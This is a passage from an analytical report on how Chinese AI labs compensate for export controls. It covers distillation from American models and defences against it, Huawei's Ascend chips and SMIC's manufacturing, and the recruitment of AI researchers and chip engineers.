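The 14B student nearly matched R1 on MATH but fell well short of it in science, which requires more stored knowledge. According to Epoch AI, about four billion tokens are enough for this kind of distillation. Training the 32B student on that many tokens once would take roughly 8 × 10²⁰ operations, about a five-thousandth of R1's training compute. That figure excludes the much larger amount of compute Alibaba had already used to train the Qwen2.5 base model. Distillation can add reasoning with little compute, but only if a lab already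 has a good model to train.

The estimated saving depends heavily on the benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute for a given score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. Olmo 3 is a broader test because it was compared on several benchmarks, where it beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can let a lab reach the same performance with several times less compute.

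A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that students taught by Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 1.9% higher in coding and 2.6% higher in mathematics than those taught by R1, although R1 itself did better on most tests. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many pairs of teachers and students, and found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B did. Teachers from a different model family than the student's often gave worse results, perhaps because their reasoning was harder for the student to learn.

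*TraceForge* (2026) found the same problem with answers from more recent teachers, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The students' coding scores depended greatly on the form of the reasoning that came with the answers. A lab that collects outputs from the best American model therefore still has a research problem to solve. It may also do well with a weaker Chinese teacher that anyone can download, so losing access to the newest American models might hurt less than it seems. However, some of those Chinese teachers may have learned from American models themselves.

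### Technical defences

American companies first try to keep distillers out by looking for repetitive prompts and coordinated accounts, checking identities more carefully and sharing warnings with one another. These methods have caught large campaigns, but only after millions of exchanges. CNAS explains that each company sees only the requests that reach its own systems, and that uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law makes companies slow to share what they see. A lab can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026) describes this practice as harder to stop than direct campaigns in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

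The other approach is to make the outputs less useful for training. OpenAI and Anthropic already show users summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on outputs, including such summaries, from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The model's score on school-level word problems (GSM8K) rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%, but it reached only 12% to 16% on the harder MATH benchmark. The starting score is so low that the model probably also had to learn how to present an answer.

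The same student reached 57% and 15% with an open teacher that showed its full reasoning. That teacher was different and much smaller, so the comparison is rough, but summaries of reasoning do not seem to prevent distillation of simpler skills.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of altering a teacher's answers. Paraphrasing them, cutting them short or adding mistakes to as many as 30% of them barely changed the student's score on a mathematics test. Only removing the reasoning made a large difference. It lowered the student's score from 67.8% to 31.4%, but it also lowered the teacher's score from 78.4% to 12.6%, a loss that paying customers would be unlikely to accept.

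This experiment provides little evidence about the weaker defences. The student had scored 68.4% before distillation, so the teacher had not improved its mathematics and the defences had no gain to block. The drop to 31.4% shows that training on bare answers can make a student worse, but a lab would notice this and discard the data.

Allouah and colleagues ran a better test of defences, because their undefended teacher clearly helped the student. One defence, which changes how the teacher chooses its words, lowered the student's GSM8K score from 57% to 34%, but a student trained with more weight on the most useful answers still reached 52%. The defence also lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87% to 82%, so honest users and this distiller each lost about five percentage points. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that,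 at milder settings of the same defence, a distiller who could ask more questions recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

These tests used small models, mostly on mathematics problems. A defence might work better on long coding tasks, where distillers have more trouble telling which answers are good. For now, a company probably can't sell a useful model and also prevent others from learning much from it.

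### Main reason or one factor among several

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. Beijing's industrial policy encourages distillation in general but contains no instruction to use American models.

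Lambert thinks distillation matters but is not crucial, and is becoming less important. In *How distillation is used today* (August 2026), he argues that labs use it mainly to start post-training, especially when a model enters a new field. For example, a lab might collect a frontier model's answers to physics problems so that its own model can solve some of them. The lab then has to generate and filter much more data and do extensive reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a larger part of a model's final ability.

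Beren goes further and doubts that losing access to American models would slow Chinese labs much. DeepSeek has shown that a model can learn to reason without copied examples. While developing R1, it took a model with only general training and trained another version from it by reinforcement learning alone. That version was somewhat odd and the training was less efficient, but it worked. Beren adds that China has plenty of experts who could write examples if labs needed them.

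CNAS sees the lack of a large Chinese industry for such expert data as a sign that labs depend on distillation. It also argues that distillation must be worthwhile, because otherwise capable firms would be making "a remarkable strategic error". That argument is weak because the mistake would be cheap. At $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, which a company might spend on data of modest value.

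The timing also counts against calling distillation the main reason. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, estimates the gap between the best American and Chinese models from a chart of Epoch AI's index. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. The American agencies date the campaigns only from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before nearly all of the known distillation. But Chinese labs may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and distillation could also have kept the gap from growing more after January 2025.

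To isolate the effect of distillation, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without data from American models. CNAS notes that outsiders lack the base model and both datasets, and that each run at frontier scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmarks cannot settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which could be because coding and science are easier to distil or because Chinese labs put more of their limited compute into skills that customers pay for.

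If distillation made Moonshot's compute go three times as far, in line with Epoch AI's rough estimate of the saving, the sixteenfold gap in training compute between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 would in effect shrink to about fivefold. That is a large contribution, but it leaves much for better engineering and other methods to explain. The calculation may also overstate distillation's contribution, because American labs distil their own strongest models and get some of the same benefit.

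Distillation is probably one of the larger reasons Chinese labs do so well with so little compute, but probably accounts for less than half of their success. It likely matters more for a lab like MiniMax, which has used Claude heavily for coding, than for DeepSeek, whose savings in compute and memory came mostly from the design of its models.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student model that only imitates its teacher's text usually ends up somewhat worse than the teacher, but labs can do more than imitate. If a teacher solves a hard problem once in ten attempts, a lab that can check the answers can train the student on only the correct one. It can also combine the strengths of several teachers, which the American agencies say Chinese companies try to do. Reinforcement learning then lets the student learn from its own attempts, so the teacher's ability does not limit how good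 it can get.

Lambert considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that a Chinese lab will pass the American frontier through distillation. He recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely, he thinks, because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 might be a partial example, since it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Lambert had argued a month earlier that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. Both claims could be true if Moonshot added the data near the end of training.

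A Chinese lab can more easily surpass the particular American model it distills from than the best American models at the time. It can start collecting a model's answers only once that model is on sale, and its own training then takes months, during which American labs keep improving their models. Epoch AI adds that American companies could keep their strongest models for internal use or offer them only to selected customers. A lab that relied heavily on distillation would then have to learn from older models or from other Chinese ones.

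*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on open Chinese models.

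## Huawei and domestic chips

Efficient methods and distillation let Chinese labs use fewer chips. They can also use Chinese chips in place of Nvidia's. Most of these come from Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company that designs the Ascend series. How much compute this adds depends on how good each chip is and how many Chinese factories can make. Foreign export controls limit both.

### What a domestic chip needs

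A chip factory uses light to print a design onto silicon wafers, then cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. AI chips need logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the logic dies at high speed. A packaging firm connects the two with thousands of tiny wires. Software turns a lab's code into instructions for the chip.

| Step | Main Chinese companies | Foreign restrictions |
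|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei, Cambricon | Huawei needs a licence for American design software |
| Logic dies | SMIC | No access to the best lithography machines; TSMC may not make Huawei's dies |
| Memory | CXMT, XMC | Ban on HBM since December 2024; controls on some tools for making it |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Few |
| Software | Huawei | None on Huawei's own software |

### How SMIC manages without the best machines

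Leading chipmakers print their finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Export bans have always kept the Dutch company ASML from selling EUV machines to China, according to Heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The closest spacing of lines that a machine can print in one exposure is about

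$$p=\frac{\lambda}{2\,\mathrm{NA}}$$

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The best DUV machines have an NA of 1.35, so they can print lines as close as about 71 nanometres apart. But the closest wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, are 32.5 nanometres apart, according to Tom's Hardware. Even splitting the pattern between two exposures would only reduce the spacing to about 36 nanometres.

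For the tightest layers, SMIC uses self-aligned quadruple patterning. The lithography machine prints widely spaced lines. The foundry then coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two lines in place of each original. Repeating the process leaves four. Other layers can need several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra step takes time, costs money and can introduce defects. The steps must also line up almost perfectly, and Tom's Hardware notes that the yield (the share of dies that work) can collapse suddenly if alignment errors grow too large.

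In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified SMIC's N+3 process in a Huawei phone chip. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of N6, a TSMC process that uses EUV for some layers. But N+3 is more expensive and less mature, and it arrived about five years later. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a TSMC process with twice the density of N+3.

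Low yields are a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the yield is

$$Y=e^{-DA}$$

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, a die of 800 mm², close to the largest possible, would have a yield of only 12%.

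This probably explains why Huawei made its dies smaller. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each, mostly made by TSMC. The Ascend 950 of 2026, which relies on SMIC, has two of about 400 mm². In the same example, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18% to 35% and give more than three times as many working dies per wafer. The actual yields may have been even lower. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from IFP, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, cites estimates of 5% to 20% for Ascend chips, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwells.

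### Ascend and Nvidia chips compared

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The table gives speeds in petaflops for 8-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Year | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2.0 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |
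| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 1.5 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 1.0 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1.0 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

Huawei's newest chip, the 950PR, is slower at 8-bit arithmetic than its predecessor, the 910C, mainly because it has less silicon. It also has half the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks it uses a slower type of memory because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. Lower bandwidth matters less for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, than for generating the answer, which takes a lot of data from memory. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for processing prompts and the 950DT for tasks that need more bandwidth.

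The 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, but less than a quarter of its speed in 8-bit arithmetic and about a seventh of its speed in the 4-bit arithmetic that some labs now use for inference. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two give the same bandwidth per dollar.

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation. The next one, the Ascend 960DT, should be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to an article in the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). But Nvidia is improving its chips too, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

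### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei can compensate for slower chips by connecting more of them. In 2025 it introduced the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs closely enough to work almost as one machine. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwells. The power figures in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

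| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Logic dies | 768 | 144 | 5.3 |
| HBM stacks | 3,072 | 576 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

The CloudMatrix is faster overall than the NVL72 but uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. Matching the speed of one NVL72 would take 60% of a CloudMatrix and about 190 kilowatts of extra power. At an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost about $130,000 a year, less than 5% of the price of 72 Blackwells at $40,000 each. Electricity is therefore a cheap substitute for chip quality, and it is plentiful in China. Patel and colleagues note that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as there is in the entire American grid.

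Huawei also used optical links to compensate for weaker chips. Copper cables can't carry signals fast enough between distant racks, so the system uses 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. Nvidia announced a similar design with 256 chips in 2022 but never put it into production, because the optical parts made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

The main limit on this strategy is that the CloudMatrix needs 3.2 times as many logic dies and HBM stacks as Nvidia's system for the same amount of arithmetic, and China is short of both. Huawei can build a powerful machine from weak chips by using more electricity and optical links, but these can't make up for a national shortage of chips.

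The CloudMatrix works well for running models. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Huawei, reports that each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second with DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 for each H800 in its own service. The H800 is about a third faster at 8-bit arithmetic, but Huawei's large network could give each of R1's experts its own die. The comparison favours Huawei somewhat, because Huawei ran a controlled test while DeepSeek was serving real users.

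Huawei's next system, due in late 2026, links 8,192 chips. At that size, it can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so performance will depend more on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the network figures outsiders would need to judge the system.

### How many chips Huawei makes

IFP's October 2025 report estimated that Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for all American chip companies. The estimate is widely quoted, and Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, repeated it to a Senate committee in June. People sometimes mistakenly attribute the 6.89 million to Nvidia alone.

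IFP took the lower figure from SemiAnalysis, which expected a parts shortage to cut Huawei's output by more than half. The higher figure came from a Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans, reprinted by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Huawei hoped to make up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Cs.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher, at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). That is about 230,000 B300-equivalents by IFP's conversion, which counts a B300 as five 910Cs. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output at 23 million H100e, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute, with an upper bound of 6%. Still, 880,000 H100e is more than the earlier forecast of about 800,000 for all the compute China would acquire in 2026.

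The table shows where Epoch AI thinks the memory for these chips comes from. The last column multiplies the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

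More than two fifths of the compute therefore depends on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the December 2024 ban, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Some HBM has continued to arrive since the ban. Patel and colleagues describe suppliers weakly soldering HBM to a cheap chip that they can legally export, so that the buyer can easily remove the memory. Only about 500,000 H100e of Huawei's output counts as substitution, and even that relies on foreign chipmaking tools.

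The total could also be too high. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. That is only $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips, although Huawei made the forecast early in the year and also uses some chips in its own cloud. In November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei hadn't named the source of its HBM. If so, Huawei may have made far fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI estimates, or found another supplier.

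Memory seems to limit Huawei's output more than logic dies do. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. But Epoch AI estimates that chips with Chinese HBM will give Huawei only about one million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. A very rapid expansion of Chinese memory production could raise this to 12 to 18 million by 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

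### Which models use Chinese chips

Most leading Chinese labs train on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

- Trained on Ascends: Huawei said it trained its 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 of its chips, at 30% of their peak speed. The speech-technology company iFlytek has also trained its Spark models on Ascends, and Z.AI said in January 2026 that it had used them for the whole training of an image model, GLM-Image.
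- Trained on Nvidia chips but run on Ascends: DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case. DeepSeek also plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. This would take half of Epoch AI's estimate for that chip's 2026 production.
- Failed training: DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends. Even with Huawei engineers helping on site, it couldn't complete a training run and returned to Nvidia.

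The failure had more to do with software and reliability than with speed. If 8,192 Ascend 950s ran at 30% of their peak 8-bit throughput, they could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about seven weeks. But one fault can halt a whole training run, whereas a fault during inference affects only the users whose requests the faulty chips are handling.

Huawei's software, CANN, is also much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. A lab running one model can tune the software for it once, but researchers training new models keep changing the design and running into new faults. Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips, has used them to train a large model, Pangu, but other labs may still find them harder to train on than Nvidia chips.

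### Did the controls help or hurt Huawei?

A common argument is that the American chip bans created Huawei's market. Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025 and was expected to rise to $12 billion, and Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said in autumn 2026 that its Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

But Beijing also kept Nvidia out. Regulators discouraged purchases of the H20, held up imports of the H200, and in 2025 banned the RTX Pro 6000D, a weakened chip. IFP expected these restrictions to be brief because Huawei couldn't meet demand, yet Beijing was still limiting Nvidia imports more than a year later. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. Beijing would probably have protected Huawei to some extent without the controls, but they gave it a stronger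 reason to.

More customers also don't help Huawei much while it can't make enough chips. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. Higher prices can pay for research, but they don't give Huawei more HBM now. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that because Huawei's supply is limited, American chips would add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei's. This seems right for the next few years if Beijing lets the chips in.

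The evidence that controls on manufacturing hold Huawei back is stronger. When it could no longer rely on TSMC's dies and Korean memory, it made a chip with less silicon and gave half of its 2026 output slower memory. It is unlikely to have chosen either if it could still have bought the earlier parts. The think tank CFR calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which are generous assumptions, its output would fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's.

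Both claims can be true over different periods. The controls have probably reduced Huawei's production a lot so far, while giving Chinese toolmakers and memory companies customers they might not otherwise have had. According to the journal American Affairs, Huawei now leads a network of thousands of companies working on chipmaking. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow Huawei and SMIC.

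How much export controls slow China's chip production depends partly on gaps in the rules for chipmaking tools. Feith complains that Japanese and Dutch suppliers still sell and service equipment that helps China expand its chip factories, and that American firms use loopholes to sell from abroad. According to Epoch AI's list, the American company Lam Research faces controls on machines that etch connections between stacked dies, but its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron doesn't.

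Huawei's long-term plan makes use of these gaps. The company wants to stack logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. The controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers, but stacking more than two would depend more on restricted tools. Huawei has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and doesn't expect to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030.

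## Recruiting researchers and engineers

A country short of chips can make up for some of the shortage by hiring AI researchers and chip engineers. AI researchers can raise algorithmic efficiency, so that a lab needs fewer chips for the same result. Chip engineers can help domestic factories make more and better chips. Much of what they know, such as how to adjust hundreds of production steps until more of the dies work, isn't written down, so a factory has to hire them or spend years on trial and error. Hiring counts as substitution rather than leakage because recruits don't bring restricted chips with them, even if they bring stolen documents.

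### Where DeepSeek's staff came from

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They extended the study to seven papers in an update for the Hoover Institution in June 2026.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
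| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 authors with American ties in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. Of the nine who had stayed for five years or more, only three were still there.

The American share is probably too high. Both studies count people who are not researchers, and DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff among its authors. The first study took its career histories from OpenAlex, a catalogue that infers them from published papers and can confuse people with the same name. Its list of DeepSeek authors' American employers includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Houston. The study also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although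 he studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China.

OpenAlex can also miss time abroad, because it doesn't record a foreign degree if the student published nothing while earning it. But The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a foreign degree. Zegart and Johnston link several of the same people to American universities, including Carnegie Mellon and Michigan. Both accounts can be right if these people made only short visits to those universities.

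DeepSeek's efficiency seems to come mostly from people who trained in China. The authors with American ties may still matter out of proportion to their number, since they average 4,108 citations each. But a few highly cited researchers could raise that average a lot, as could one cancer researcher mistaken for a DeepSeek author.

### Where leading AI researchers work

Several groups have tracked researchers who published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives Paulson Institute figures for 2019 and 2022. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a newer study that traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. The Economist sampled 600 papers from the same year. The table combines their results.

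| Conference | Authors working in China | Authors working in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 27% to 28% | 42% to 46% |
| 2025 | 37% to 41% | 32% to 34% |

China's share rose at least as much in the three years before the chip controls as in the three years after, so the growth in Chinese talent was not mainly a response to scarce chips. It did, however, give Chinese labs more people to work on efficiency once chips became scarce.

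Most of the growth came from researchers who never left China. Among authors with a first degree from China, about a third of the 2019 group had stayed there, compared with 68% of the 2025 group. Half of all the 2025 authors had a first degree from China, so those who stayed account for about 34 of the 37 percentage points in The Economist's figure for China.

Measures based on NeurIPS papers probably overstate how far China has caught up. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need conference papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at labs that publish little. In Carnegie China's ranking of employers, Google fell from first place in 2022 to below Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST in 2025. Google's drop could easily reflect greater secrecy rather than a loss of good researchers.

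### Moves from American labs to Chinese firms

A few senior people have left American AI companies for Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic research in its Seed team. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

Moves from American institutions to China are still uncommon among researchers of Chinese origin. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 such researchers who were working in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. But the ten were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities.

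One of the founders was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), Yang returned to China in 2019 after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon to start a company, although Apple wanted to hire him. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, the year he founded Moonshot. If he returned in 2019, he left the United States before the chip controls existed.

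Chinese researchers trained abroad have become more likely to return. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share working in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. China has had much less success recruiting foreigners, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way.

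Hiring a star researcher does not quickly produce a leading lab. Tencent was still missing from scaling01's comparison of the leading Chinese labs seven months after Yao's promotion, but a new chief scientist may need longer than that to change a company's models.

### Compute per researcher

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a lab with few chips may struggle to attract the people who could help it compensate for the shortage. American companies use compute to recruit. When Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta's superintelligence lab in 2025, he promised more compute per researcher than any rival offered. Large computing clusters were also one of the attractions of China's big internet companies during the language-model boom, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

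Access to compute is only one of the things researchers and engineers consider when choosing an employer. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's largest internet companies in the year to November 2026, some for start-ups that presumably have far fewer chips. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. Annual pay for the most sought-after people reached 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million). These moves spread knowledge between China's labs without adding anyone to the country's workforce.

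How much compute a person could get elsewhere matters for recruitment. DeepSeek credited 148 people with research and engineering on V3, so its training cluster had about 14 H800s for each of them. Its older cluster of 10,000 A100s would add nearly 70 chips per person. That is probably less than a researcher at OpenAI can use, but much more than a new graduate would get at most universities. This may help explain why Chinese labs recruit well at home but attract few people from American labs, though salaries, visas and family matter too.

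Chinese labs run short of chips even when they have hired good people. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while American labs could devote far more to next-generation research. Since compute and researchers are probably gross complements, China's large supply of talent can offset only some of the chip shortage and makes additional chips more valuable to Chinese labs.

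### Engineers from TSMC, Samsung and ASML

Chip engineers can relieve the shortage more directly by helping China make the restricted input. SMIC has hired from TSMC almost since its founding in 2000. TSMC accused SMIC of obtaining trade secrets through former employees, and SMIC agreed to settlements of $175 million in 2005 and $200 million in 2009.

SMIC's best-known recruit is Liang Mong-song, who worked on advanced processes at TSMC and then Samsung before becoming SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017. SMIC began volume production of 14-nanometre chips two years later and was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022. It is not known how much of this was due to Liang, because SMIC also had many other engineers and could still buy good foreign machines, although it had not reached 14 nanometres with those machines alone before he arrived.

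Recruitment has continued despite prosecutions. In March 2025, Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa as a front to hire engineers in Taiwan. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to the Chinese memory maker CXMT. South Korean prosecutors charged ten more people in December over leaks to CXMT. The prosecutors said one engineer had copied hundreds of Samsung's production steps by hand, which would avoid the digital traces left by downloading files.

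Memory engineers may be the most valuable recruits for Chinese AI, because Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory seems worse than its shortage of logic dies. CXMT's slow progress with this memory shows that experienced staff cannot quickly solve every production problem.

The most ambitious project is an attempt to build an EUV lithography machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype. Recruiters had offered signing bonuses of three to five million yuan. The machine could generate the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. A major obstacle was the lack of optics as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, because former ASML staff could tell the team what the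 machine needed but could not supply mirrors that only Zeiss knows how to make.

### The US-persons rule

In October 2022 BIS also began requiring US persons to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips in China. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. The rule applied even if the work involved no American goods. It covered logic chips of roughly 14 to 16 nanometres or below and the more advanced types of memory.

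ASML responded immediately by telling its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American staff at the memory maker YMTC began to leave. A year later BIS exempted individuals who work for companies from the United States and many allied countries, so the restriction then applied mostly to Americans working for Chinese companies.

The rule has two large gaps. It doesn't apply to the Taiwanese, Korean and Dutch engineers who know the most about leading production processes and EUV machines, and Americans can escape it by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a career at Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials, was listed as American in the company's earlier annual reports but as a Chinese citizen in its report for 2024. The rule probably caused serious disruption in its first months and has mattered less as Chinese firms have found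 replacements.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding's case is the clearest recent example of an employee taking AI know-how from an American company, but it also shows how little a thief may achieve. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the material described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models.

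While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and applied to a city-sponsored talent programme, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

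A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September he was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities linked to a Chinese start-up investor.

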